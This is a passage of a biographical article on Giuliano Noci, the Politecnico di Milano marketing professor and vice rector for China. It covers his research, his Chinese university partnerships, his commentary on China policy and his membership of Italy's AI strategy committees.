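# Giuliano Noci: academic career, work with China and public views on artificial intelligence

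## Engineering degree, marketing research and the digital observatories

Giuliano Noci (born in Mantua in 1967) is an Italian academic who holds the chair of Strategy and Marketing at the Politecnico di Milano, Milan's public university of engineering, architecture and design. Since 2011 he has also been its vice rector (*prorettore*) for China, the professor to whom the rector delegates the university's work relating to that country. He has belonged since 2023 to the committee of experts that advises the Italian government on its strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), and he writes on technology and geopolitics in the Italian press. One person rarely holds all these roles, and Noci came to AI policy from management and marketing, without a body of research on AI.

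Noci's degree is in management engineering (*ingegneria gestionale*), which combines mathematics, physics and production technology with economics, accounting and the organisation of firms. The nearest equivalent in other countries is usually industrial engineering. This background explains how a marketing professor came to work at an engineering university and why so much of his research consists of indicators, classifications and surveys.

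The main source for the dates is Noci's own *Curriculum Vitae*, which he signed in February 2026 and the Italian defence ministry put online. He studied for his degree at the Politecnico from 1986 to 1992 and graduated with honours. He has taught strategy and marketing at the university's business school since 1996 and became full professor in 2002. From 2003 to 2012 he also headed the school's marketing teaching, and for a decade he ran the division that designs courses for companies.

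### Firms and the environment

Noci's early research dealt with pollution and green products, and his regular co-author was the management scholar Giovanni Azzone. In the mid-1990s firms faced growing demands to improve their environmental record and prove it, but they had no common way of measuring it. In *Defining Environmental Performance Indicators*, Azzone, Noci and colleagues (1996) proposed a framework with four groups of indicators: the state of the environment, the company's environmental policy, its environmental management systems, and its products and processes. For the last group they relied on an ecobalance, an account of the materials and energy a company takes in and the waste and emissions it puts out. Separating the groups is useful because a company can have a written policy and a management system and still pollute as much as before.

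Two other papers applied the same approach to narrower problems. *Measuring the Environmental Performance of New Products* (Azzone and Noci, 1996) addressed how to assess "green" products over their whole life cycle, at a time when it was unclear how a firm's accounting information could contribute. *Defining operating environmental strategies* (Azzone, Bianchi and colleagues, 1997) classified the strategies that firms follow in their operations and compared this classification with the behaviour of Italian companies.

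### The observatories

From 2006 Noci's work turned to digital technology. Much of it ran through the Osservatori Digital Innovation (the observatories), research programmes of the Politecnico's School of Management that track how firms and public bodies use digital technology. The university founded them in 1999, and there are now more than 50, with over 160 researchers, analysts and professors. According to Digital Innovation Observatories' *Who we are*, more than 650 private companies pay for almost all of the research. The observatories call the arrangement "pre-competitive", meaning that companies that may be rivals contribute to the same study and share its results.

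Each observatory works in yearly cycles. Researchers hold a kick-off meeting, discuss progress with sponsors in workshops, present the findings at a public conference and follow up with webinars and reports. The research relies mostly on surveys of consumers and businesses, interviews, focus groups and estimates of market size. Digital Innovation Observatories' *What we do* also counts more than 260 papers in international journals. Osservatori Digital Innovation's *Il punto di riferimento sull’Innovazione Digitale in Italia* (2024), a presentation of the programme, offers sponsors, besides the data, a say in the research, their logo on an observatory's communications, speaking slots at events, and the contact details of consenting participants as possible customers.

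Politecnico di Milano's biography of Noci, *Noci Giuliano*, credits him with launching and directing "numerous" observatories since 2007. It lists the Multichannel, Mobile Marketing, Internet Media and Omnichannel Customer Experience observatories and a media convergence laboratory on the business side, and the Digital Agenda, eGovernment and Territorial Marketing observatories on the public side. It does not distinguish the ones he launched from the ones he only directed. Reports and press releases from the time confirm that he was scientific head in at least three cases.

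The Multichannel Observatory, the best documented of them, studies people who mix shops, websites and phones when they buy. Its founders began the project in autumn 2006 and had first results in 2007, according to Osservatorio Multicanalità's *Dai mass media alla multicanalità di massa?* (2012); the partners by then were the market research company Nielsen and the agency Connexia. That edition put multichannel consumers at 27.8 million, or 53% of Italians over 14. Osservatorio Multicanalità's *Crescono i consumatori multicanale* (2020) put them at 46.5 million, or 88%. Noci was then scientific head, Nielsen was still a partner, and Amazon Advertising, Atos, ShopFully and KPMG supported the work. The number almost certainly rose, but the size of the rise is less certain because the researchers redrew their consumer categories in both editions. The 2020 total also includes 20.1 million cautious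 users, of whom only 11% bought online. Noci was still the observatory's scientific director when TG Poste (2023), the Italian post office's news service, reported his view that the population was splitting in two by its ability to deal with companies across several channels.

The funding model is harder to defend in advertising research. The Internet Media Observatory estimates the size of the Italian advertising market from interviews and published sources, surveys consumers, and discusses its work with a board of large advertisers. The observatory's *L’Internet advertising tocca i 2,4 miliardi di € (+9%)* (2017), which names Noci as scientific head, puts the internet's share of Italian advertising spending in 2016 at 30%, with 67% of that going to the large online platforms. The sponsors of that edition included eBay, the advertising technology firm Criteo and the sales houses of Italian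 broadcasters, all of which had a commercial interest in how the market looked. This does not show that the figures were wrong, and such sponsors can supply data that an outsider would struggle to get. But their interest is a reason to read the observatories' market estimates differently from a journal article with a published questionnaire and a stated error.

Noci was one of three scientific heads of the Digital Agenda Observatory. For the observatory's *Italia digitale* (2019), the researchers worked closely with the state's digital agency and the government's digital transformation team, and involved more than 250 people from politics, public administration and business. Italy then ranked 24th of 28 countries in the European Commission's index of digital progress. Noci and his co-authors argued that the ranking was partly out of date because it used data from the middle of the previous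 year or earlier, and pointed to systems already in use, such as electronic invoicing and a national population register.

### What changes a public office

The academic counterpart to that work is a survey that Noci published in 2021 with Luca Tangi, Marijn Janssen and Michele Benedetti. Benedetti also co-wrote the observatory's 2019 report. *Digital Government Transformation* examines why some public bodies reorganise themselves around digital technology while others only install it. It defines transformation strictly, as radical change enabled by digital technology that leaves an organisation's processes, culture, roles and relationships in a new state.

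Between January and May 2020 they sent a questionnaire to the official addresses of Italian public bodies and received 491 usable answers, 460 of them (94%) from municipalities. Just over half of the organisations had 20 employees or fewer. Respondents rated 17 statements from 1 to 5. Five were about how far digitalisation had changed the organisation. Six were about barriers, of which three were organisational (lack of political support, managerial support and coordination) and three were cultural (resistance to change, bureaucratic culture and fear of innovation). The other six were about what managers did, such as communicating a shared vision, training staff and setting short-term and long-term goals.

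The authors analysed the answers with structural equation modelling. The method uses each group of statements to measure something that nobody can observe directly, such as "cultural barriers", and estimates how strongly these hidden quantities are related. A standardised coefficient of 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the first quantity goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the second, with the other factors in the equation held constant.

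| Relationship tested | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' activities and transformation | 0.573 | below 0.001 |
| Organisational barriers and transformation | −0.148 | 0.044 |
| Cultural barriers and transformation | 0.060 | 0.387 |
| Managers' activities and organisational barriers | −0.113 | 0.043 |
| Size of organisation and transformation | −0.004 | 0.925 |
| Size of organisation and organisational barriers | 0.193 | below 0.001 |

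Management is by far the strongest factor in transformation, and organisational barriers slow it only slightly. Surprisingly, organisations with more cultural resistance had not transformed less (third row), although respondents rated resistance to change the highest of the six barriers, at an average of 3.56 out of 5. Technology had changed information systems (3.63) and processes (3.39) more than structure (2.91) and culture (2.81).

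The authors caution that their method does not establish that better management causes change to succeed. The sample is also a problem, because 70% of respondents were public managers or directors. Each respondent rated both the quality of management and the success of the change, and someone pleased with one will tend to be pleased with the other, which probably inflates the 0.573. The 460 municipalities are only about 6% of Italy's roughly 8,000, and the more digitally minded may have been more likely to respond. The finding on culture is more convincing because it contradicts what the authors expected. It also fits an earlier Dutch survey by the same four researchers, *Barriers and Drivers of Digital Transformation in Public Organizations* (Tangi, Janssen and colleagues, 2020), which concluded that enough outside pressure can overcome the barriers officials perceive.

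### Consumers' reactions and the Pheel laboratory

Noci's third line of research measures the body to try to capture what surveys miss, since surveys record only what people can report about themselves. In 2017 he founded Pheel (Physiology, Emotion and Experience Laboratory), which combines the Politecnico's expertise in biomedical engineering, design and management. It has room for up to eight measuring stations. According to Politecnico di Milano's *PHEEL*, the staff infer attention and mental effort from an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity), stress or relaxation from heart and breathing sensors, excitement from the skin's electrical conductance, interest from eye movements, and emotions such as joy or disgust from the face. The laboratory's services include tests of advertisements, packaging, apps and negotiations.

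An experiment in *Frontiers in Psychology* shows how such measurements work in practice, although it took place in a university bioengineering laboratory that the paper does not identify as Pheel. *Consumers Emotional Responses to Functional and Hedonic Products* (Bettiga, Bianchi and colleagues, 2020), which Noci wrote with three co-authors, questions the common belief in marketing that products people buy for pleasure ("hedonic" ones) stir emotion and practical ones do not. The researchers recruited 21 people aged 22 to 25, but faulty recordings reduced the sample to 18.

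Each participant did two minutes of arithmetic to raise stress, rested for three minutes to provide a baseline, and then browsed a web page about a product for up to five minutes. One page showed a body scale, the practical product, and the other showed an MP3 player. The two pages had the same layout, and half the participants saw the scale first. The researchers recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and EEG throughout. Participants then filled in a questionnaire on how aroused, pleased and involved they had felt.

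Neither the physiological measures nor the questionnaire answers differed significantly between the products. Bettiga and colleagues then compared the two kinds of measure. For the MP3 player, one index of heart and breathing activity agreed with reported arousal. For the scale, participants with a stronger response on a skin conductance measure tended to report less arousal (a correlation of −0.48). The researchers concluded that practical products arouse emotion but consumers fail to notice it, and suggested that marketers consider emotional messages for such products too.

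The data are too thin for that conclusion. With 18 people, the study was likely to detect only a large difference between the products, so finding none does not prove that they are equal. For each product, seven physiological measures were compared with three questionnaire measures, making 42 pairs in all. The paper marks three pairs as significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. For the MP3 player, the expected match appeared for arousal but not for pleasure or involvement. The paper acknowledges that the laboratory setting was artificial and that only two electronic devices were tested. It also warns that high arousal can mean delight or irritation, so a laboratory like Pheel cannot determine from a skin sensor alone whether a customer likes what is on the screen.

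Noci has also been scientific director of a second laboratory, the Metaverse Marketing Lab, since 2022, according to *Giuliano Noci*, his vice rector profile at Politecnico di Milano. The lab studies the role of immersive technologies in people's purchases and companies' strategies, according to 5G Italy's *Giuliano Noci*.

### Citations, and the place of AI

The Politecnico's biography also reports that in 2023 Stanford University, with the publisher Elsevier, placed Noci among the top 2% of the world's most cited researchers. The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues compile the ranking from Elsevier's Scopus database. They combine several citation measures into one score, give extra weight to papers on which a researcher is sole, first or last author, and compare researchers within their own subfield. One version covers whole careers and another covers a single year's citations,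 and the biography does not specify which included Noci. The score measures how much other scholars cite a person's work, including to disagree with it, and does not assess whether the findings are correct.

On 18 June 2026, Noci's profile on Rankless, a website about scholars' citations, listed 51 papers and about 3,600 citations. An older Rankless profile, based on the open database OpenAlex, listed 41 papers and 2,700 citations, but counted only citations from papers that had themselves been cited. The newer profile assigns 15 of the papers to environmental sustainability in business and 14 to sustainable supply chains, two topics that may overlap. Work from the 1990s therefore still makes up a large part of Noci's scholarly record.

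None of the studies described here is about AI. The 2021 questionnaire covered digitalisation in general, and the 2020 experiment used signal processing and ordinary statistics to study shoppers. The observatories have had a separate programme on artificial intelligence since at least 2017, but Noci's biographies do not list it among those he launched or directed.

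## Vice rector for China: campuses, partnerships and Italy's China policy

Before taking on China, Noci became the rector's delegate for Russia and India in 2006, according to Politecnico di Milano's biography. He held the Russia role until 2013 and the India role until 2010. In his work on Russia, he looked for industrial partners for Italian companies and spent three years coordinating an Italy–Russia task force on technological innovation for Italy's economic development ministry. The biography lists no results from the task force and no projects in India.

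The China post dates from 2011. The university's website translates its Italian title, *Prorettore del polo territoriale cinese*, as Vice Rector for the Chinese Campus. The university also uses *polo territoriale* for its branches in Italian cities such as Lecco and Cremona, but the China post covers agreements with several Chinese universities. According to Noci's CV, Noci designed the plan for the Politecnico's relations with China and helped carry it out. This means negotiating double degrees (one course of study leading to degrees from two universities), joint laboratories and research projects. The CV also credits Noci with starting partnerships with Tsinghua University in Beijing and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and with promoting an agreement between Italian start-up incubators and 19 Chinese ones. It does not name the Chinese incubators or date the agreement.

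### Tongji University in Shanghai

The oldest project, the Sino-Italian campus at Tongji University, has operated since 2006, before Noci became vice rector for China. His CV describes his role only as coordinating the campus's activities. Tongji also runs a joint programme, PoliTong, with the polytechnics of Milan and Turin. According to the China-Italy Chamber of Commerce, Tongji and the Politecnico di Milano have trained nearly 1,000 Chinese and Italian double-degree students. That averages fewer than 100 a year over more than a decade.

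Since 2016 Noci has been a member of Tongji's board of trustees, a small advisory group of outsiders who comment on the university council's strategic plans.

### The joint school in Xi'an

The Xi'an project is larger and much better documented. Contacts began in 2007, when a doctoral student from Xi'an Jiaotong University spent time in Milan, according to Politecnico di Milano's *The project*. The two universities signed their first double-degree agreement, in electrical engineering, in 2012. On 7 September 2019 they opened a building of about 11,000 square metres, designed by Politecnico architects for 2,000 students and 100 teachers. Politecnico di Milano's *Xi’an* (2019) describes it as the university's first physical campus outside Italy, which leaves out Tongji.

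China's education ministry approved the joint school three years later, in 2022, and teaching began that September with 117 students in architecture and 119 in industrial design engineering, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Start of the Joint School’s first Academic Year*.

Students take all their courses in Xi'an and earn a bachelor's degree from each university. The Politecnico sends professors and teaching assistants, who teach more than a third of the core courses. The school is not a separate legal entity. In *XJTU-POLIMI Joint School* (2022), the Chinese partner, Xi'an Jiaotong University, presents the school as part of a national education plan launched by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the government. It also describes the school as in line with the education plan for the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links with other countries.

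Politecnico di Milano's *First graduates of the XJTU-POLIMI Joint School* (2026) reports that the first 105 students, all in industrial design, graduated on 24 June 2026. That is 88% of the 119 who started in 2022, assuming that nobody joined later. The architecture degree takes five years, so its first students should finish in 2027. The school has since added electrical engineering, and degrees in intelligent manufacturing and materials science are due to start in 2026. Xi'an Jiaotong says the school's students have won more than 120 national and provincial prizes. The teaching is therefore well established, although an annual intake of this size would take years to fill a building for 2,000. The start-up incubator that the university planned in 2019 appears only in statements of aims.

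Noci's CV describes the school as "fully financed" by the Chinese government but does not specify whether this covers the building, the running costs or both. The distinction matters because the Politecnico supplies staff every year. Neither the Politecnico's announcement of the opening nor Xi'an Jiaotong's description of the school mentions funding.

Credit for the school is also shared. The Politecnico's biography of Noci states that he "created and coordinated" the project. But *Shaping a Decade of Collaborative Success* (Long and Bi, 2023), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, credits Sergio Pignari, the school's executive associate dean, with the pivotal role. Pignari is also the rector's delegate for the school, according to Politecnico di Milano's *XJTU-POLIMI Joint School*.

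Chinese records confirm that Noci was involved early. He led a delegation to Xi'an on 1 September 2011 and told the university's party secretary, Wang Jianhua, that the Politecnico wanted more student exchanges, more disciplines and more joint research, according to China Daily's *The delegation from Italy's Politecnico de Milano* (2011). He returned in January 2012 to discuss industrial design and smart electricity grids, according to China Daily's *Professor Giuliano Noci Vice Rector of Politecnico di Milano* (2012). The first double degree followed that year, and the school now offers degrees in both industrial design and electrical engineering. Noci visited again in August 2024 with the rector, Donatella Sciuto, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *POLIMI delegation visits XJTU-POLIMI School* (2024). It seems most likely that Noci opened and negotiated much of the relationship at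 university level, while Pignari built the school and runs its Italian side.

In 2024 the two universities signed a memorandum on an "international campus" in Xi'an. So far they have announced only that they intend to create it.

### Tsinghua in Milan, and Sidera

The project with Tsinghua, by contrast, brings a Chinese university to Italy. The Politecnico's biography of Noci credits him with the idea. The rector of the Politecnico and the president of Tsinghua signed the agreement in Beijing on 22 February 2017, in front of the Italian and Chinese presidents, Sergio Mattarella and Xi Jinping.

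In its press release, Politecnico di Milano (2017) promised a platform on its Bovisa campus, in north-west Milan, that would attract Chinese investment in innovation by the end of that year. Companies that invested would get privileged access to courses and laboratories, and could open a research branch on the site. Its partner, Tsinghua University, instead announced a "Sino-Italian Design Innovation Hub", its first base for education and research in Europe. It unveiled the hub on 17 April 2018 together with an arts and design institute (Tsinghua University, *The Unveiling Ceremony of the China-Italy Design Innovation Hub*).

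A new company, Sidera (Sino Italian Design, Innovation, Education and Research Alliance), took on the business side. Tus-Holdings, which runs Tsinghua's incubators and science parks, was to own 60%, and the Politecnico's foundation 40%. *La Cina sceglie Bovisa come hub europeo* (Fondazione Politecnico di Milano, 2018) stated that Chinese companies would open research centres on a 23,000-square-metre site. In it, Noci said that Italian companies now had privileged access to the Chinese market. Sidera's stated purpose, however, is to serve Chinese companies that want to work with Italy, through postgraduate courses, access to the Politecnico's laboratories and support for start-ups.

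Noci sits on Sidera's board. Italian law requires public bodies to review their shareholdings every year, so there is an official record of how the company has done. Politecnico di Milano's *Analisi delle partecipazioni societarie 2023* (2023) gives these net profits:

| Year | Sidera's net profit |
|---|---|
| 2018 | €9,284 |
| 2019 | €3,847 |
| 2020 | €2,382 |
| 2021 | €34,567 |
| 2022 | €93,546 |

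Sidera failed two of the law's tests. Companies fail the first if they have no employees or fewer employees than directors, and the second if their turnover averaged €1 million or less over three years. The university's commission attributed the low turnover to the pandemic, noted that activity had increased in 2022 and that the directors were unpaid, and kept the stake because it considered Sidera strategic. It also wrote that many large Chinese companies had said they intended to work with the platform, but it did not name any of them.

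These are the results of a small consultancy, and they fall far short of the 2018 announcement. The pandemic is a reasonable explanation for 2020 and 2021, since the business depends on bringing Chinese managers and engineers to Milan, but not for 2019, when profit was under €4,000. The company was then in its second year and may have had little time to find customers. The commission was also judging its own university's project and relied on a report by the foundation's vice president.

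Tsinghua's design activities in Milan have continued. In November 2025 its Milan institute and the hub helped organise a two-day conference on art and design education with more than 100 participants, according to China.org.cn's *Tsinghua art academy AADTHU hosts global conference in Milan* (2025). Under the 2017 agreement, the Politecnico's incubator, PoliHub, was meant to work with Tsinghua's, but Reuters reported in January 2026 that the Politecnico's foundation would transfer PoliHub to Tech Europe Foundation, which is backed by ION, a financial technology and data group.

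### Polimilano, and the kind of expertise involved

Noci was also chief executive of Polimilano Educational Consulting from 2012 to 2016 and is still on its board. The Politecnico founded the company, which has its registered office in Beijing and provides postgraduate training and technology transfer. According to Noci's CV, it has trained "several hundred" Chinese technicians and managers. The figure is undated and has no outside source. It is unclear who owns the company today. The Politecnico's 2023 review lists 17 companies in which the university held a direct or indirect stake at the end of 2022, and Polimilano is not among them.

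Noci's expertise on China comes from building ties between universities and businesses. His CV lists English as his only foreign language, and the research on China that it mentions is about commerce. As a research fellow at Shanghai Jiao Tong since 2009, he has studied Chinese trade fairs and how luxury brands sell to Chinese consumers. He also advises a Tsinghua management programme on fashion and luxury. The masthead of Fondazione Italia Cina's *Mondo Cinese 169* lists him on the journal's scientific committee, alongside specialists in Chinese language and history. In 2015 he received the "China-Italy Science Technology Innovation Cooperation Contribution Award", according to his vice rector profile, which does not name the awarding body.

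Noci comments on China policy with fifteen years' experience of negotiating with Chinese universities and officials, which few Italian commentators have. He also has a stake in good relations with China, because the Xi'an school needs the Chinese ministry's approval and Sidera has a Chinese majority owner.

### Made in China 2025 and the Belt and Road

Noci's commentary overlaps most plainly with university business in *Insight*, an article for the magazine *Business Chief* from around the time of the Milan hub's launch. It is about "Made in China 2025", the industrial plan that Beijing launched in May 2015. Noci compares the plan with Germany's Industry 4.0 programme but considers it broader, because it also covers quality, green development, training and small firms. He lists its measurable goals, which were for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and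 70% by 2025, and for the country to have 40 manufacturing innovation centres by 2025.

Noci names artificial intelligence as one of the plan's ten target areas. This is slightly inaccurate, because the official ten include information technology and robotics but not AI, which received its own national plan in 2017. He presents the Milan hub as one of the plan's innovation centres, where Chinese companies could get training in AI and robotics, and predicts that it will become "the biggest Chinese innovation pole in the world". By 2022 Sidera's turnover was still too low to pass the legal test.

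The article does not cover what the 70% goal would mean for Italy. If Chinese factories buy more of their components at home, foreign suppliers lose sales, and Italy is a large exporter of industrial machinery. Noci implies that Italy gains more as China's "technological partner" than it loses as a supplier. That is possible, but if Italy trains its Chinese customers to make what it sells them, it will need to keep developing new products.

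He was more critical about the Belt and Road. In March 2019 Italy became the first member of the G7 group of large advanced economies to sign a memorandum on joining it, and its allies objected. Speaking to the Italian business news site FIRSTonline soon afterwards, Noci called the agreement positive but said that, as it stood, it was above all a political success for China. Italy now had to "proceed to the collection". He wanted three concrete returns:

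- joint ventures in the ports of Trieste and Genoa, so that Italy would not lose control as Greece had at Piraeus;
- easier access to the Chinese market for Italian food, chemicals and pharmaceuticals;
- joint business with China in other countries, particularly in Africa, where the energy company Eni gave Italy a strong position.

Noci said that settling for a symbolic signature would be a very serious mistake. He blamed Italy's weak position on its small companies, its traditional focus on the Atlantic, Africa and the Middle East, and above all a lack of political vision during China's boom between 2000 and 2012. He rejected the charge that Italy had isolated itself, and accused France and Germany of defending their own lead in the Chinese market. He conceded that countries should stop acting alone and that Europe needed a single line on China, which is hard to reconcile with supporting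 an agreement that Italy signed by itself.

Italy's trade deficit with China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, as exports grew from about €13 billion to about €16 billion and imports from about €32 billion to more than €57 billion. Giorgia Meloni's government told Beijing in December 2023 that Italy was leaving the agreement. Noci's warning about an empty signature therefore holds up better than his hope that the agreement would help close the trade gap. The agreement probably did little to widen the gap, since European countries that never signed also imported much more from China in those years.

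The same interview covered security concerns about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that the United States wanted its allies to exclude from 5G mobile networks. Noci argued that the supplier's nationality did not matter and that Italy should set up an authority to monitor and certify the equipment, roughly as Britain was doing. He mentioned that the Politecnico was taking part in a 5G trial in Milan with Huawei as technical partner. The main American objection was that the Chinese government could later put pressure on Huawei, and certification offers less protection against that than against flaws in the equipment.

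As of 2021, the Italian government had taken no steps to limit or ban particular university collaborations with China, whereas the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had introduced restrictions on national security grounds. The Politecnico's plans for Xi'an included robotics and autonomous driving, which have both military and civilian uses.

After Italy's withdrawal, Noci continued to argue that Europe underestimates China. In *Il silenzio di Pechino proiettata nel futuro, l’Europa immobile* (2025), a column for the business newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, he contrasts the dusty, noisy Beijing of the early 2000s with the quiet city he found on his latest trip. He takes the quiet as a warning that China is moving at a speed Europeans no longer notice.

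## Company boards, ministry posts and the national AI strategy

Noci advised the Italian state long before AI became a political subject. From 2003 to 2010 he worked in the Interior Ministry's internal control service as an expert in management control, which means checking whether an organisation's spending and staff achieve its goals. He also belonged to the Infrastructure Ministry's technical mission unit, which helps plan and oversee public works, with a brief to promote cooperation between Italy and China. For the prime minister's office he helped write guidelines on bringing digital technology into Italy's textile and mechanical engineering districts. Politecnico di Milano's biography of him lists all three roles but dates only the first.

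Noci's company posts, apart from those at Polimilano and Sidera, have little to do with China. He chaired Explora, which promoted Milan's tourism and culture abroad for the Expo 2015 world's fair. The Milan Chamber of Commerce, the Lombardy Region and the Expo company owned it. He then sat on the boards of MIP, the Politecnico's business school, from 2015 to 2019, and of the sportswear maker Macron from 2019 to 2025.

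These dates follow the Politecnico's biography, which conflicts with an older document. The Ministero della Difesa's *Nota biografica di Giuliano Noci*, a CV that Noci signed in March 2022, lists the MIP seat as current and does not mention Macron. It also lists the Infrastructure Ministry post as current, but the text was probably written around 2018 and signed again without an update, so it is weak evidence of when that post ended.

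Noci also advises companies in sectors such as cars, telecommunications and digital platforms. He has worked as a technical expert in court cases, including for Lloyd's over the Costa Concordia shipwreck and for the Amenduni family in the trial over the Ilva steelworks. In 2025 he launched the Hub della Conoscenza ("knowledge hub"), which he directs and which aims to make eastern Lombardy more competitive. In 2026 he started an innovation and development zone for Lombardy's food and farming industry, with more than 35 associations and institutions.

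### The strategy committee of 2023

Italy already had an AI programme for 2022–2024, but it was completed in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In July 2023 the government's committee of ministers for the digital transition decided to revise it. A decree of 13 October created a committee of experts to support Alessio Butti, the under-secretary for technological innovation.

*Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a press release from the state's digital agency, AgID, lists thirteen members, including Noci. The coordinator was Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria who then headed the Italian association for AI. The others included Paolo Benanti, a priest who advised Pope Francis on AI; Maria Chiara Carrozza, president of the national research council; the astrophysicist Viviana Acquaviva; the constitutional lawyer Edoardo Raffiotta; and the science communicator Marco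 Camisani Calzolari. Antonio Teti had joined as a fourteenth member by July 2024, according to AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024).

The press release does not explain how Butti chose them. The committee signed the strategy collectively, a secretariat at AgID helped to draft it, and nothing in the published record ties any passage to Noci. Much of the strategy is about how companies and public offices take up new technology, which is Noci's field, so he may have influenced the chapter on businesses, but another member, Agostino La Bella, came from the same discipline.

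### What the strategy proposes

The full text of AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* came out on 22 July 2024. It contains 24 actions in four areas (research, public administration, business and training) and three that support all four areas.

The committee concluded that Italy does good research on AI but makes little use of it. The country ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022. But according to the Politecnico di Milano's own AI observatory, only 15% of small and medium-sized firms had started a pilot project that year. Italy had 0.68 AI start-ups per million inhabitants, against 2.05 in France and 1.99 in Germany. It also had the lowest share of graduates in computing and communications in the European Union.

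The committee repeated an estimate that generative AI could raise Italian GDP by up to 18.2% a year. The estimate comes from a study by Microsoft, which sells such systems, and the consultancy The European House – Ambrosetti. The figure is implausible as yearly growth and probably describes a total gain.

The committee concluded from this diagnosis that Italy should build its own AI systems as well as buy them, a conclusion open to dispute. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The 2024-2026 Strategy* called this goal "the dream of a national path to AI". The first risk on the committee's list is "not doing", which it took to include merely importing foreign products. It feared that Italy would depend on suppliers abroad and that systems trained elsewhere would spread values foreign to Italian society. The committee conceded that the largest models often cost more than Italy can spend, so it proposed public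 funding for Italian and multilingual models aimed at particular uses, such as health care and public administration.

The strategy provides guidelines for public offices on adopting, buying and developing AI, and includes a few national projects instead of many local ones. Its training measures would bring AI into schools and every university degree, retrain workers, and fund at least 40 scholarships a year for each of the five branches of the national AI doctorate.

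The plan relies on two of the shared actions. One is a national registry of datasets and AI models, to which every publicly funded project would have to contribute. The other is a foundation under the prime minister's office, which would manage the money, run the registry and report on progress every year.

### The measures for businesses

Most of the help for companies would come through local "facilitators" controlled by the foundation. Each would cover one or more supply chains, such as furniture, clothing, food or industrial automation. A facilitator would first assess a company's technology and identify where AI could be useful. It would then work with Italian software firms to build a tool for a need shared across the supply chain, and individual companies would adapt the tool themselves. This suits an economy of small firms, because a furniture workshop can rarely afford to commission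 an AI system, but hundreds of workshops have similar problems.

Facilitators would also collect data on the skills that distinguish each trade, use them to train AI systems and add them to the national registry. Those skills are often a company's main advantage, so its owner may not want competitors to benefit from them. To address this, the committee proposed setting levels of access, using techniques that allow analysis without exposing the underlying data, generating artificial datasets, and paying rights holders when someone uses their data for profit. It is uncertain whether these measures would persuade a family firm to take part, and the registry would be of little use if companies stayed away.

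The other four measures are more conventional:

- **Funding.** A dedicated pool of money would support software firms that develop AI and other companies that adopt it, alone or in networks. The support could take the form of ordinary finance, venture capital, private equity or vouchers to spend with a facilitator.
- **Joint laboratories.** A company and one or more universities would run a laboratory together, or several companies from one sector would share a centre with public researchers. The partners would manage intellectual property jointly and train doctoral students and technicians.
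- **Start-ups.** The state would strengthen existing incubators, connect start-ups with established companies as customers, and encourage university laboratories on a British model where researchers work alongside business professionals. Universities would also adopt common rules on licences and on their shares in spin-off companies.
- **Legal compliance.** Grants or advice would reduce the cost of meeting the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, especially for high-risk systems. Small firms would get help to enter "sandboxes", where they can test a product in a controlled setting.

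The strategy's weak point is accountability. According to the chapter on monitoring, every action already has a numerical target, but the descriptions of the business measures contain none, and the funding measure gives no amount. The committee also decided to monitor only whether actions reach their goals, not what they cost. That leaves general indicators, such as the share of small firms using AI, which would probably have risen without any strategy.

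A later economics paper, *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), recommends guiding companies through adoption, helping specialised suppliers to grow, and investing in legal certainty, shared data and easy access to computing centres. It warns against relying on non-selective subsidies. The facilitators, the support for software firms and the registry fit this advice well. The funding pool may not, because the committee gave no criteria for choosing projects. There is also a gap in computing power, because the committee called for more investment in it but the infrastructure action is about communication networks.

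### Law 132/2025 and the committee of 2026

Parliament gave the strategy a legal basis with Law 132 of 23 September 2025, Italy's general law on AI. Article 5 of *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) commits the state to promoting AI to raise productivity, particularly in very small, small and medium-sized firms. Article 19 requires the prime minister's office to prepare and update the strategy in agreement with the national AI authorities, after consulting the ministers for business, universities and defence. The committee of ministers for the digital transition must approve it at least every two years.

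The experts recommended one specialised agency to supervise AI, separate from the national cybersecurity agency. Parliament's law instead gives the role to two existing bodies, AgID and the cybersecurity agency itself (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). The same Senate record describes a new committee to coordinate the public bodies and foundations that already work on AI, which looks like a looser arrangement than the single foundation in the strategy.

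The government is still working out the details of the law. On 10 June 2026 ministers gave preliminary approval to two decrees under it, one of them on the authorities' powers and the use of AI in training (ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026)). Regional and local governments gave their opinion on that decree on 20 July, according to Conferenza Unificata's *Parere, ai sensi dell'articolo 24, comma 1, della legge 23 settembre 2025* (2026).

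Butti asked the prime minister in February 2026 to have the strategy updated, and on 6 May he signed a decree from the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri) naming a new thirteen-member committee for 2026–2028. Five of the members served on the first committee: Greco (again the coordinator), Benanti, Camisani Calzolari, Raffiotta and Noci. Four of the new members represent government departments, which had no seats of their own in 2023. With La Bella gone, Noci appears to be the only management scholar left.

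The committee reports directly to Butti. It can hear from companies, researchers, local authorities, trade unions and business associations, and can request studies if they are free. Members receive no fee or expenses. They must sign a confidentiality agreement and may not disclose what happens in meetings or the results of any studies. The committee works until 31 January 2027 at the latest, although the under-secretary can reactivate it afterwards.

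Secrecy lets members speak freely, but outsiders cannot tell who argued for what. This matters because the members are unpaid experts, many of whom have other professional interests. Noci, for example, advises digital platforms and telecommunications companies, which AI policy affects. The decree allows changes to the membership if a potential conflict of interest arises, but does not require members to publish their interests. No draft of the new strategy or record of a hearing appears to have been published by early December 2026, less than two months before the deadline.

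### The observatory on AI at work

Noci's other government post on AI, at the labour ministry, has produced results sooner. Article 12 of Law 132/2025 provides for an observatory on the adoption of AI at work. In *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto del lavoro*, Ingrao and Marinelli treat Article 12 and the articles before and after it, which cover employers' use of AI and the professions, as the law's chapter on labour.

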